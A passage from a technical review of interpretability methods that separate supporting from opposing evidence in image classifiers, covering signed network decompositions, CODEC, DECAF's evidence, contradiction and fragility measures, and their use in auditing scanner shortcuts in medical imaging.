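max(p − n, 0) equals max(p, n) − n, because both are p − n if p is larger and 0 otherwise. The new p is therefore max(p, n), while n stays the same. Every step multiplies by a weight that is zero or positive, adds, or takes a maximum, so increasing its inputs never decreases its output. The final p is g and the final n is h. Both functions are also convex, meaning their slopes never decrease along any straight line.

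For example, suppose a network has inputs of 1 and 2, first-layer weights of 3 and −1, and a second-layer weight of −2. The inputs enter through the positive stream.

| Step | p | n | p − n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 3 and −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight −2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| ReLU | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The last column matches the original network at every step. The weight of −2 sends twice the old p to n and twice the old n to p, and the ReLU then raises p from 4 to 6. Both streams have grown to 6, although the output is 0.

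The same rules cover convolutions, constants and connections that skip layers. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value among neighbouring positions, needs a longer version of the identity. Zimmermann and Loho offer a simpler "winner-takes-all" rule, which passes on both streams from the position where p − n is largest. This rule gives the right difference, but it allows the two parts to decrease when an input rises.

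The split leaves no residual of any of the three kinds, because g − h accounts for the whole score. It has no separate term for content that the network ignores, but such content can still add equal amounts to both streams. If two hidden units both output x, and the next layer gives them weights of 3 and −3, then p and n each gain 3x and the score doesn't change.

The streams can also differ from the total supporting and opposing evidence. The earlier unit had 3 in support and 5 in opposition, but its streams after the ReLU are 5 and 5, so the amount of support is lost and only the amount of opposition is preserved.

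### Keeping the streams small

Values in the streams can only accumulate, because nothing cancels until the final subtraction. In the convolutional network VGG16, values in late layers reach about 10¹⁸ without a correction, and rounding errors reach about 10⁹. Shifting both streams by the same amount corrects this. For example, streams of 1,000,001 and 1,000,000 can become 1 and 0, with the same difference, and the shift does not affect the gradients of g and h. In their experiments, Zimmermann and Loho multiply a layer's streams by 0.1 whenever a value exceeds 10, then correct them so that their difference matches the original network.

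The gradients of g and h grow in the same way and need a second shift. Suppose g responds to a hidden unit's p at a rate of 101 and to its n at a rate of 99. The method subtracts α times the sum of these two rates from each of them, where α is a setting between 0 and 0.5:

- With α = 0.5, it subtracts 100, which leaves +1 and −1. These are multiples of the original network's gradient, so the split has no effect.
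- With α = 0.4, it subtracts 80, which leaves 21 and 19.
- With α = 0, it subtracts nothing.

The method repeats this at every layer, so with α = 0.4 the part the two rates share shrinks to a fifth of its size each time. The results are no longer true gradients of g and h.

### SplitGrad, SplitCAM and SplitLRP

Zimmermann and Loho build three attribution methods on the split. SplitGrad averages the shifted gradients over all feature maps of a layer. SplitCAM multiplies these gradients by the activations at each position and adds up the products, as LayerCAM does, but omits LayerCAM's final ReLU and so keeps negative values. SplitLRP applies relevance propagation to both streams, starting from the output of g, and produces one map per stream. Zimmermann and Loho interpret the positive stream's map as evidence for the prediction and the negative stream's map as evidence against it. The two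 maps add up to the output of g, so the difference between them need not add up to the score, which is g − h.

The researchers tested the methods on ImageNet-S, which contains photographs with outlines of the objects. They used 50 images to choose layers and settings and 566 to measure the results. On VGG16, SplitCAM's highest value fell on the object in 93.8% of the images. Guided backpropagation, the best older method, reached 88.7%, and integrated gradients reached 79.7%. LayerCAM was slightly better than SplitCAM at identifying pixels whose removal lowers the score. On ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, SplitCAM and LayerCAM were almost equal at finding the object (97.2% and 97.1%), and ordinary relevance propagation was better than any of the new methods at identifying pixels to remove.

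The choice of α had a large effect. The table gives the share of images in which the highest value fell on the object, for one late layer of VGG16 with the winner-takes-all rule.

| α | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGrad | 89.8% | 94.7% | 95.6% | 88.9% | 40.1% |
| SplitCAM | 86.8% | 93.8% | 93.3% | 61.3% | 85.5% |

A random map reaches 45.8%, so SplitGrad without a shift did worse than chance. With the exact pooling rule it reached 64.1%, still far below the original gradient. The best maps thus come from adding a little of the split to the original gradient, and the right amount has to be found by trial and error.

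These results show little about opposing evidence because all maps in the table use absolute values, which discard the sign. The test would also penalise a map for correctly showing that a network relied on the background. Zimmermann and Loho mention spurious cues only as a reason for wanting explanations.

SplitLRP's ranking of the pixels also hardly changed when the researchers replaced the weights in the last three layers of VGG16 with random numbers (rank correlation of at least 0.99). This is a problem because a map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal.

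The two parts separated more clearly in small networks that the researchers trained from the start as a difference between g and h. These networks classify handwritten digits, and h receives the image with black and white reversed. The gradient of g then follows the strokes that are present, while the gradient of h marks strokes that are missing. For an image of a 3, the h part of the score for "8" responds to the gaps that ink would have to fill to turn the 3 into an 8. The researchers could not establish this separation in VGG16 or ResNet18. In VGG16, the gradients of g and h look much alike because they differ only by the gradient of the original network.

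### The same score has many splits

The main objection to the method is that the split is not unique. For any function k, f = (g + k) − (h + k), and if k never decreases when an input rises, neither do g + k and h + k. Suppose k is 100 times the brightness of a corner pixel. That pixel now appears to be strong evidence both for and against the class, although the score has not changed.

Mathematicians have looked for a criterion that would single out one split. In *Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions*, Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich (2024) study functions made of finitely many linear pieces, which include everything a ReLU network can compute. Each can be written as a difference of two convex functions in infinitely many ways. A natural choice is the split with the fewest pieces, but no known finite procedure is guaranteed to find it. The problem becomes finite if we fix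 in advance where g and h may bend. For networks with one hidden layer, there is then a single smallest split. But adding a linear function to both parts creates no new bends, so counting pieces does not rule out the example with the corner pixel.

The construction of Zimmermann and Loho avoids this ambiguity by assigning each weight entirely to one side and having each ReLU pass on the maximum of support p and opposition n. Other rules are possible. The ReLU output max(0, p − n) also equals p − min(p, n), and here too neither part decreases when p or n increases. With 3 in support and 5 in opposition, this version gives streams of 3 and 3 instead of 5 and 5. The parts are then no longer convex in general, but it is unclear why evidence should be convex.

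The split also depends on how a network computes its score, because the rules apply to the weights. For positive x, one network might output x directly, while another computes 3x − 2x. Their scores are identical, but the supporting and opposing streams are x and 0 in the first network and 3x and 2x in the second.

The construction leaves other choices to the user, such as how to divide the image between the streams at the start, how to shift them, and which layer to examine, and these choices affect the maps. For SplitLRP in an early layer of VGG16, the highest value fell on the object in 83.6% of images when the streams were scaled, and in 69.8% when a different shift replaced the scaling. The network and its scores were the same in both cases. In their conference slides, Zimmermann and Loho list finding an optimal split as an open question.

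### Supporting and opposing hidden units

Hidden units can also be sorted by their effect on the score without rewriting the network. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) introduces CODEC, which extends integrated gradients to units inside the network. As the input changes from the baseline to the image, CODEC multiplies each change in a unit's activation by the rate at which the score responds to that unit, then adds up the products. If a unit's activation rises from 0 to 4 while this rate stays at −0.5, its contribution is −2. The activation alone would not reveal this negative effect, because a ReLU's output is never negative.

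Melander and colleagues applied the method to the highest class score that ResNet-50 gave each of 50,000 photographs. They grouped the units into channels, each of which responds to one pattern at many positions, and added up each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also had large negative ones. This correlation weakened in later layers, where a channel's contributions were more often of one sign. They suggest that early channels may need both signs because edges and textures are strongly correlated across the image. Cells in the retina remove similar correlations by combining excitation and inhibition.

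This finding matters for audits based on a channel's net contribution. Scanner grain is a fine texture, which early layers are well suited to detect, and its positive and negative effects could cancel in the net figure.

To test whether the contributions reflect what the network uses, the researchers identified groups of channels that tend to contribute together and switched them off. For the class "black widow", they switched off 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely associated with it. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. Choosing channels by their activations instead was less effective.

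In the deeper half of a vision transformer, removing the features most active for a class harmed other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues conclude that some features represent a class but lower its score. An auditor who took their activity as support for the class would mistake evidence against it for evidence in its favor.

CODEC's groups share a limitation with Grad-CAM, because the researchers built them from positive contributions only and so left out opposing evidence.

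### Image content that cancels between the two sides

A unit's sign does not show which image content its effect depends on. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) examined this by turning each channel in the last layer of a convolutional network back into a picture. The method sends the channel's activations backwards through the network's derivatives. Small correction steps, trained to reproduce the original image, adjust scale and offset along the way. Shu then multiplied each picture by the weight connecting its channel to a class, and added up the pictures with positive weights separately from those with negative weights.

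Both sums showed the whole scene, including the background. For bird photographs and the network ConvNeXt-Base, 42.5% of each sum's energy (squared pixel values) lay on the bird. This is no more than an even spread would give, since the objects cover roughly 40% to 55% of the image. When Shu added the positive and negative parts together, the share on the bird rose to 72.2%.

The explanation is that the channels share most of their image content. Shu writes the picture Vᵢ of channel i as CᵢB + δᵢ, where B is the scene common to all channels, Cᵢ is its strength in this channel, and δᵢ is what is specific to the channel. With class weights wᵢ, the combined picture is

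Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ = B Σᵢ wᵢCᵢ + Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ

If the positive and negative weights balance so that Σᵢ wᵢCᵢ is close to zero, the common scene cancels and only the channel-specific content remains. For example, if the positive part is 10 on the background and 12 on the bird, and the negative part is −10 on the background and −9 on the bird, their sum is 0 on the background and 3 on the bird.

In the bird photographs, a single shared pattern accounted for an average of 77.4% of the energy of the channel pictures, compared with at most 15.2% in scrambled controls. Shu found the same concentration on the object in four convolutional networks, on photographs of both birds and pets, but not in a vision transformer tested on pets. The pictures also depend on the correction steps. Without training, these steps produced pictures that looked little like the image, so the pictures are not a direct record of what each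 channel contains.

Some evidence links the pictures to the network's decisions. Shu marked the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat and ranked the channels by how much of the energy in each channel's picture fell on the tail. Removing 70% of the channels, starting with those most concentrated on the tail, lowered the average probability of "Birman" on the test images to 0.61. Removing channels at random gave 0.83, and starting with those least concentrated on the tail gave 0.88.

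Because of cancellation, an auditor could see a hospital's background in the supporting channels even when it doesn't affect the score. Background that remains after adding the opposing channels would be a better reason for suspicion. Shu found that when the images were corrupted, the background reappeared in the combined pictures and accuracy fell. But the corruption was unrelated to the labels, so this experiment does not show how the pictures would look if the network had learned a shortcut.

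## Splitting the reaction to a changed input into aligned, opposed and vanishing parts

An auditor who suspects that a network relies on a background or a scanner can change that factor and see how the prediction reacts. But a network that ends up with a different answer can react as strongly as one that reacts only while the image is incomplete, so the size of the reaction is not enough to tell them apart. DECAF, which Lei You published in August 2026, follows the reaction while both versions of the image gradually appear. It separates reactions that agree with the final difference in prediction, reactions that oppose it, and reactions on image pairs with almost no final difference.

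### From a pair of images to E, C and F

DECAF starts from a counterfactual pair, two inputs x⁺ and x⁻ that differ in one factor only, such as the same bird in front of two backgrounds. The user chooses a score q, which can be any number the model returns. The final difference is

d = q(x⁺) − q(x⁻)

The method then reveals both inputs step by step from the same uninformative image, such as a strong blur. At stage t, which runs from 0 to 1, the model sees the partly revealed inputs x⁺(t) and x⁻(t), and its response is

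r(t) = q(x⁺(t)) − q(x⁻(t))

The response starts at 0, where the two inputs are identical, and ends at d. If the reveal involves random noise, both inputs receive the same noise, so they differ only in the factor under test.

The user also sets a threshold ε, the smallest final difference that counts as an effect. This determines what happens to each response:

- If |d| is at least ε and r(t) has the same sign as d, the response counts as evidence.
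- If |d| is at least ε and r(t) has the opposite sign, it counts as contradiction.
- If |d| is below ε, it counts as fragility, whatever its sign.

As a formula, let a be 1 if |d| ≥ ε and 0 otherwise, and let s be the sign of d. Then

e(t) = a · max(s·r(t), 0)
c(t) = a · max(−s·r(t), 0)
f(t) = (1 − a) · |r(t)|

E, C and F are the averages of these values over all stages and all pairs. Each response goes to one part in full, so the parts add up to the average size of the response:

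Abs = E + C + F

The table shows two hypothetical pairs with a threshold of 0.05 and four stages that count equally.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (d) | E | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.1375 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Pair B | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.115 |

In pair A, the final difference of 0.30 is positive and above the threshold. The three positive responses add up to 0.55, and 0.55 / 4 = 0.1375. The negative response at the first stage gives a contradiction of 0.10 / 4 = 0.025. In pair B, the final difference of 0.01 is below the threshold, so all four responses count as fragility, and their sizes average 0.115.

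The result depends on how we weight the stages. Lei You uses the trapezoidal rule, which gives the first and last stages half the weight of the others. If we add the starting point, where the response is 0, and space the stages evenly, this rule lowers E for pair A to 0.10 and leaves C at 0.025.

### Three axioms and a threshold

Lei You proves that this rule is the only one that satisfies three axioms:

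- **Conservation:** the three parts are never negative and add up to |r(t)|.
- **Endpoint gating:** a pair with a final difference of at least ε has no fragility, and any other pair has no evidence or contradiction.
- **Directional support:** a response with the sign of d contains no contradiction, and a response with the opposite sign contains no evidence.

The proof has two cases. Below the threshold, gating sets evidence and contradiction to zero, so by conservation the whole response goes to fragility. Above the threshold, gating sets fragility to zero and directional support sets either evidence or contradiction to zero, so the whole response goes to the remaining part.

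Conservation also prevents the ambiguity of splitting a network into g − h, because it fixes the sum of the parts as well as their difference.

The theorem assumes a sharp threshold without justifying it. Pairs with final differences of 0.049 and 0.051 may behave almost identically, but with a threshold of 0.05, all of the first pair's response counts as fragility and none of the second's does. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 turns pair B's fragility into evidence of 0.0775 and contradiction of 0.0375, although the model and the images are the same.

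How much this matters depends on how many pairs lie near the threshold. Lei You shows that when the threshold moves from ε₁ to ε₂, each part changes by at most

B × (share of pairs with ε₁ ≤ |d| < ε₂)

where B is an upper limit on the average response of a single pair. For example, if B is 0.4 and 3% of the pairs lie between the two thresholds, E, C and F can each change by at most 0.012.

### What the parts mean

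Evidence in DECAF consists of responses that agree with the final difference, whether the changed factor raises or lowers the class score, so it is not the same as supporting evidence for a class. In the linear example at the start, the two machines' scans differ by 0.54 in their probability of malignancy, so d is +0.54 or −0.54, depending on which scan comes first. Swapping the scans also reverses the sign of every response, so E stays the same. A coloured patch that makes a network call a malignant lesion benign would also produce a high E in an audit of the malignancy score. An auditor has to check the sign of d to find out which way a cue pushes the prediction.

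Similarly, contradiction means a response that opposes the factor's overall effect, not evidence against the class. It can distinguish an effect that disappears in some contexts from one that reverses. Suppose changing a factor shifts the score by 0.4 in three quarters of contexts. The table shows what happens if the effect vanishes or reverses in the remaining quarter.

| In a quarter of contexts, the effect | E | C | Abs |
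|---|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| vanishes | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| reverses | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A reversed effect has the same Abs as a stable effect and the same E as a vanishing one. C is above zero only for the reversed effect, so E and C together distinguish all three cases.

Lei You states that the parts describe observable responses, not their hidden causes. For example, fragility may arise because partly revealed images look unlike anything in the training data, because the model is close to changing its answer, or because of how it converts scores into probabilities.

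The last of these causes can hide a shortcut. Suppose a classifier's logit is linear, its starting image has a logit of 0, and the reveal mixes in each image at a steady rate. For the same patient, one scanner leads to a final logit of 8 and the other to a logit of 5. The logits differ by 3, but the probabilities are 0.9997 and 0.9933, only 0.006 apart. Halfway through the reveal, the logits are 4 and 2.5, and the probabilities differ by 0.058. With a threshold of 0.02 on the probability, DECAF classifies this response as fragility, even though the same response measured on the logit is evidence of strong reliance on the scanner.

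Following the reveal adds nothing when the score is linear and the reveal is a steady blend, because then r(t) = t × d. All responses have the same sign as the final difference and their average size is half of |d|, so E adds no information beyond d. Contradiction can appear only if the model's response to the factor depends on what else is visible, or if the reveal is uneven.

### Tests on artificial scenes

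Lei You first tested DECAF on 3D Shapes, a collection of 480,000 computer-generated scenes. Each scene combines six factors, such as wall colour, floor colour and object shape, and the collection contains every combination, so one can change a single factor and keep the other five the same. The networks were ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. In the main reveal, the scenes emerged from random noise with the same average colours and correlations as the images.

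The test of evidence used a planted shortcut. Networks learned to recognise the object's shape from scenes in which the wall colour almost always went with the correct label. Lei You measured reliance on the wall without DECAF by taking a network's accuracy on scenes where this link held and subtracting its accuracy on scenes where the link was reversed. Accuracy would fall from 95% to 5% for a network that used only the wall, and would not change for one that used only the shape.

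DECAF's measure was the evidence for wall colour minus the evidence for shape. Across 52 checkpoints (states of a network saved during training), its correlation with the loss of accuracy was 0.936. The checkpoints came from only eight training runs, so they aren't independent, but the 90% interval from resampling whole runs was still only 0.885 to 0.961. In two of the runs, the network relied on wall colour throughout. In the other six, evidence and reliance rose and fell together.

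To test F, the measure of fragility, Lei You trained 18 networks to recognise shapes while ignoring floor colour in complete images. One group also learned to react to the floor in partly revealed images, a second learned not to, and a third received no such training. F was highest in the first group and lowest in the second. It also closely tracked how often new changes to the floor colour altered predictions in partly revealed images. This shows that F generalises to other changes, but not that a fragile network is less reliable on complete images.

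The test of contradiction used 30 networks trained on object colour. When the wall had its original colour, the object's colour always determined the label. With a different wall colour, the rule stayed the same, shape replaced object colour, or the rule reversed, depending on the task. The intermediate stages were complete scenes in which the wall colour had a growing chance of being swapped, up to 50%. C correlated at 0.961 with how often the predicted labels reversed, compared with −0.036 for Abs.

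A separate set of 30 networks on five tasks were not trained to produce a particular response. In these networks, fragility made up an average of 96.8% of the response for factors with no final effect. For factors with a clear effect, the average was 64.1% evidence, 12.5% contradiction and 23.4% fragility. These averages cover many pairs, so a factor can have a clear effect overall but none on some scenes.

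### Tests on tables

DECAF needs only a model's outputs, so it also works on models without gradients. Lei You trained 135 classifiers on 240,000 records from Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest from 54 properties of the land. The classifiers included logistic regression, small neural networks and three kinds of decision-tree models. Lei You also added two artificial yes-or-no features to each dataset: a candidate factor and a context that could change the factor's effect.

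The training data for 90 classifiers were designed to preserve, remove or reverse the factor's effect in the other context. For the remaining 45, the factor was meant to be almost irrelevant in the original context but potentially important in the other. The table shows rank correlations with what the trained models did on new data. "Simpler summary" is the better result from two alternatives computed from the same responses: their net value, in which opposite signs cancel, and the amount that opposes the final difference.

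| Behaviour in the other context | DECAF | Abs | Final difference | Shapley values | Simpler summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect stays the same | E: 0.864 | 0.804 | 0.657 | 0.781 | 0.878 |
| Effect reverses | C: 0.987 | −0.207 | −0.001 | −0.205 | 0.974 |
| Prediction changes despite no original effect | F: 0.974 | 0.588 | 0.148 | 0.481 | 0.965 |

DECAF was much better than Abs at detecting reversals and hidden sensitivity. Most of this advantage probably comes from keeping the signs of the responses, since the simpler signed summaries in the last column did almost as well. They were also slightly better than DECAF at detecting a preserved effect.

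The models often did not learn the effect that the training data were designed to produce. When the data reversed the factor's effect, random forests reversed it in 82% of cases and neural networks in 74%. Logistic regression and two kinds of boosted trees almost always suppressed the effect instead. Logistic regression is linear, so it cannot reverse the effect of one feature depending on another. C was zero for these three kinds of models, which matches their behaviour. Planting a shortcut in the training data therefore does not prove that a model uses it as intended.

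Lei You also used the three parts to infer each classifier's mechanism, without fitting anything to known answers, and was correct in 58.7% of cases. The correlations are therefore better evidence for comparing models than for diagnosing a single model.

### Tests on photographs with swapped backgrounds

The tests on natural images use ImageNet-9, a set of photographs for measuring how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from another photograph of the same class; in Mixed-Rand, from a photograph of a random class; and in Mixed-Next, from a photograph of the next class in a fixed order.

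Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images both contain a pasted object, so comparing them largely cancels out the traces of cutting and pasting. A ResNet-50 was right on 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. Its accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the originals, but only 6 of those points depend on the background's class. Across the models that Xiao and colleagues tested, the difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand was between 6 and 22 points.

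Lei You examined 72 models with these images. Twenty-four were existing classifiers, and the other 48 came from training six kinds of networks twice on each of four versions of the photographs. The score was the probability of the correct class, not the logit, and the threshold was 0.02. Each reveal began with a blurred average of the two images and blended in each image over nine stages, which took 18 runs of the model per pair.

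One test checked whether DECAF can find images on which a model relies on the background. The test counted a model as relying on the background in an image if it recognised the object in Mixed-Same, but the random background changed its answer or lowered the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20. E identified these images with an AUROC of 0.930 and Abs with 0.900, but the size of the final difference did better, at 0.960. Lei You notes that this is expected because the definition of reliance is based on the final difference. For an auditor who only wants to know whether a changed background alters the answer, comparing the two complete images takes less computation and is more accurate.

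A second test was for hidden sensitivity in pairs with a final difference below 0.02. A pair counted as sensitive if blurring, noise or another disturbance of the background changed the answer or shifted the probability by at least 0.20. F had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.433 for Abs and 0.635 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

However, F and Abs are equal by definition for every pair below the threshold, so they rank those pairs identically. The gap most likely arose because the comparison also included pairs above the threshold, where F is always zero. In that case, F does better at least partly because it excludes pairs that cannot count as sensitive by definition. The result does not show how well F separates sensitive from stable pairs among those with no final difference.

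### The 96.4% figure

Using 32 of the audit's 72 models and 768 objects, Lei You matched cases that showed different behaviour but had almost the same total response, with Abs values differing by no more than 5%. This produced 8,289 comparisons. The behaviours recorded were reliance, hidden sensitivity and switching from the object's class to the class of the new background. In 96.4% of cases, the largest of E, C and F corresponded to a behaviour that was present, compared with 35.0% for Abs.

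The 35.0% is close to guessing because a single number cannot distinguish the three behaviours. The matching does not control the final difference. Reliance usually requires a large final difference, and hidden sensitivity requires one below 0.02, the same threshold that DECAF uses. The threshold can therefore separate most of these cases without the reveal.

Contradiction is less directly linked to switching to the background's class than in the artificial scenes, because such a switch normally involves a large final drop in the probability of the object's class, and responses that agree with this drop count as evidence. A case can also show several behaviours, and DECAF received full credit if its largest part matched any of them.

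Other analyses of the same data show a smaller advantage. When Lei You grouped cases by Abs and measured how well each part identified its own behaviour, the average AUROC was 0.677 for DECAF and 0.517 for Abs. In another test, a small classifier learned to predict the behaviours from summaries of the responses and was then tested on a family of networks not used in training. It reached 0.862 with DECAF's parts and the final difference, and 0.867 with simpler statistics, such as the net response and how often its sign changed. Six kinds of attribution map together reached 0.737. Adding them to DECAF raised the result to 0.918, so where a network is sensitive and how its response develops provide partly different information.

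### The reveal path changes the result

Lei You compared the gradual blend from a blurred image to the complete one with a path that replaces the blurred image square by square on an 8 × 8 grid. Both paths used the same models and complete images, so the final differences and the set of pairs below the threshold did not change.

| | E | C | F | Abs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size with squares, relative to the blend | about 1 | about 1.8 | over 4 | about 1.8 |
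| Agreement in ranking models, random backgrounds | 0.86 | about 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Agreement in ranking models, next-class backgrounds | 0.77 | about 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.26 |

The last two rows are rank correlations between the two paths. Ranking the models by Abs gives almost unrelated orders on the two paths, while ranking them by E or C gives similar orders, which is a good reason to separate the parts.

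Fragility depends strongly on the path. Changing the path raised it more than fourfold with the same models, so a value of F means little unless the path is known. The increase may have occurred because an image with both sharp and blurred squares is less like the network's training images than an evenly blurred one, but the experiment does not test this. Two different orders of the squares gave nearly identical results, and the overall comparison was nearly the same at thresholds of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05.

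Even with a fixed path, the spacing of the stages affects the average. If most stages lie near the end, the average gives more weight to nearly complete images, where the response is close to the final difference.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, avoid partly revealed images by following a cue through the layers of the network instead. They run the network once on an image with the cue and once on a matching image without it. At a chosen layer, they replace the features at the cue's location with those from the run without the cue, and let the network finish. The share of the cue's effect that this removes is

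W = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

For example, if the score is 5 with the cue, 2 without it and 2.3 after the replacement, W is 0.9. Wang and Lu found that W stays high in early layers and then drops because the cue's influence has spread to other locations.

Their method keeps only cues whose removal lowers the score of the predicted class by at least a set amount. It therefore leaves out opposing cues and the pairs that DECAF would assign to fragility. It would also be of little use for scanner noise that covers the whole image, because the replacement would cover every location and W would be 1 at every layer regardless of how the network works.

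### When the complete images are enough

DECAF can also rank image regions by importance. The pair is then the original image and a copy with one region removed, and the region's rank depends on its E. Lei You compared these rankings with the measured effects of removing regions, using the final difference alone as a reference.

The reveal helped when the test removed parts differently from DECAF. On FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with separate parts, DECAF ranked the parts using one kind of removal, and the test measured their effects using two others. With five stages, DECAF's rankings had an average correlation of 0.403 with the measured effects, compared with 0.324 for the final difference alone and 0.271 for integrated gradients. The gain over the final difference was largest for a vision transformer, at 0.19, and smaller for ResNet-50, at 0.06. On VGG-16, DECAF did slightly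 worse than the final difference.

DECAF's advantage on the bird test disappeared when the test used the same removal as the explanation. The final difference then reached a correlation of 0.913, higher than every version of DECAF. On ordinary photographs divided into 16 squares, the final difference had a correlation of 0.371, while DECAF had 0.367 with five stages and 0.379 with nine. On a third collection, where the outlines of object parts were known, covering each part gave 0.477 and DECAF gave at most 0.363.

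Lei You also reports that, on a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, five-stage DECAF was as accurate as integrated gradients with 32 steps and 4.75 times faster. But integrated gradients did slightly better with 16 steps than with 32, and DECAF was about 2.4 times faster than the 16-step version.

### What a scanner audit would need

Lei You did not test DECAF on medical images, so how it could apply to scanners is an inference from the method and existing scanner data.

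An audit would need pairs of images that show the same patient but come from different scanners. These are easiest to get for tissue samples, because a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on several machines. Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, scanned 48 slides on five machines and aligned the scans to produce 480 tissue regions with five images each. When they plotted the images without matching them, images from different scanners overlapped so much that the scanners seemed similar. When they measured each image relative to the same tissue on a reference scanner, the features of a standard pretrained network clearly separated the scanners. This shows that the network encodes which scanner was used, but not that a diagnosis would rely on it.

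*UWarp* (Schieb, Hadjadji and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a classifier's output changes with the scanner. The team scanned 50 slides of breast tissue on five scanners and ran a classifier that predicts whether chemotherapy will eliminate the tumour. Its output ranges from 0 to 1. Depending on which two scanners were compared, the average difference was 0.05 to 0.12 for the same small patch of tissue and 0.02 to 0.11 for whole slides. The classifier therefore reacts to the scanner even when the tissue is identical. A DECAF audit could start from the same pairs of scans and add a gradual reveal.

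*A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* (Warrington, Torchi and colleagues, 2025) provides brain images of 20 people who each visited six scanners. Nine of them also had five repeat scans on one machine, which could help to set the threshold. If a classifier's score usually differed by up to 0.03 between two scans of the same person on the same machine, a lower threshold would treat ordinary variation as an effect of the scanner. All the participants were healthy, so these images could reveal whether a scanner makes a healthy brain look ill, but not whether it hides a disease.

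When no real pairs exist, a generative model can redraw an image as if it came from another scanner. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) does this for chest X-rays and mammograms. If the redrawing also changed the anatomy, the classifier's reaction to that change would be mistaken for an effect of the scanner.

The auditor would also have to choose a path before seeing the results. Revealing the image square by square suits a shortcut in a definite place, such as a background or a ruler, but scanner grain covers the whole image. If both scans are blended in steadily from a common starting image, the difference between them grows in proportion to t, so the scanner's trace appears at the same rate as the anatomy. Repeating the audit with a second path would show how much of the fragility depends on the path. Using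 the logit as well as the probability would prevent very confident predictions from hiding a scanner effect.

The final difference would show whether changing the scanner changes the prediction, which is the main question. High fragility would be a reason to test the classifier on poor or incomplete scans, where less of the anatomy is visible and the scanner might have more influence.

An unfamiliar scanner can disturb a network that never associated scanners with disease, so a large E would not prove that the classifier had learned a shortcut. The sign of d helps distinguish these cases. If most of the ill patients in the training data came from one scanner, a learned shortcut should make that scanner raise the score for illness in most patients. A general disturbance need not follow the pattern of the training data.

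## Splitting a diagnosis along concepts with two opposing ends

DECAF measures how a classifier reacts to a factor that the auditor has already chosen. To find factors to test, the auditor can use DDxBasis, a medical image classifier by Huang and colleagues. It expresses each class score as an exact sum over four to six "axes", each with two opposing ends called poles. The model learns its axes from diagnoses alone, and the researchers name the poles afterwards. Methods that measure how much variance a list of concepts explains start with named concepts instead.

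### From image patches to a class score

DDxBasis processes images with a frozen encoder, a pretrained network whose weights no longer change. The main version uses DINOv3, which was trained on ordinary photographs. DINOv3 divides each image into 196 patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers at each of its 12 layers.

At each of the 12 layers, 12 detectors called slots compete for the patches, which divides the image into regions such as the lesion, its border and the background. Each slot records the average content of its region and how the features vary within it, which preserves texture. Huang and colleagues call each of the 144 slots a concept, which here is a learned pattern that need not match any medical term.

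In each image, concept u has a presence gᵤ between 0 and 1. A fixed weight Wᵤₖ determines how much the concept adds to class k when it is fully present. With a constant bₖ for each class, the score is

scoreₖ = Σᵤ gᵤWᵤₖ + bₖ

The weights are never negative, so a concept can raise a class score but cannot lower it. Opposing evidence appears only when we compare two classes, as with the fur that counted against choosing "cougar" over "lynx".

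### How concepts form axes

It typically takes 15 to 27 concepts to account for 80% of the evidence that favours the predicted class over its rival. DDxBasis therefore groups the concepts into axes. It uses six axes each for skin lesions, bone marrow cells and chest X-rays, and four for each of two collections of blood cells. Each concept has membership weights that sum to 1 across the poles, which are the opposing ends of the axes, and most concepts end up on a single pole. An axis's evidence for a class is the sum of its concepts' evidence, weighted by membership.

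The table shows a hypothetical skin lesion with three concepts, two axes and constants of zero.

| Concept | Pole | Presence | Melanoma | Mole | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaks | Axis 1, positive | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| Regular network | Axis 1, negative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Pen mark | Axis 2, positive | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 | +1.8 |
| **Score** | | | **4.7** | **2.3** | **+2.4** |

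Axis 1 contributes 2.9 to melanoma and 2.3 to mole, a difference of +0.6. Axis 2 contributes a difference of +1.8, so the pen mark accounts for three quarters of the model's preference for melanoma.

The poles describe where an image lies on a scale, not whether evidence supports or opposes a diagnosis. Both poles of axis 1, for example, add to the melanoma score. The image's position on axis 1 is the presence on the positive pole minus the presence on the negative pole, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An axis can also hide a conflict, as axis 1 does here by combining +1.6 and −1.0 into +0.6. For each axis, DDxBasis maps every concept's difference to its region of the image, so the two values remain visible if they come from different places.

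The training procedure favours axes with four properties:

- Different axes carry different information.
- Each axis accounts for 8% to 35% of the evidence for the predicted class over its rival, on average.
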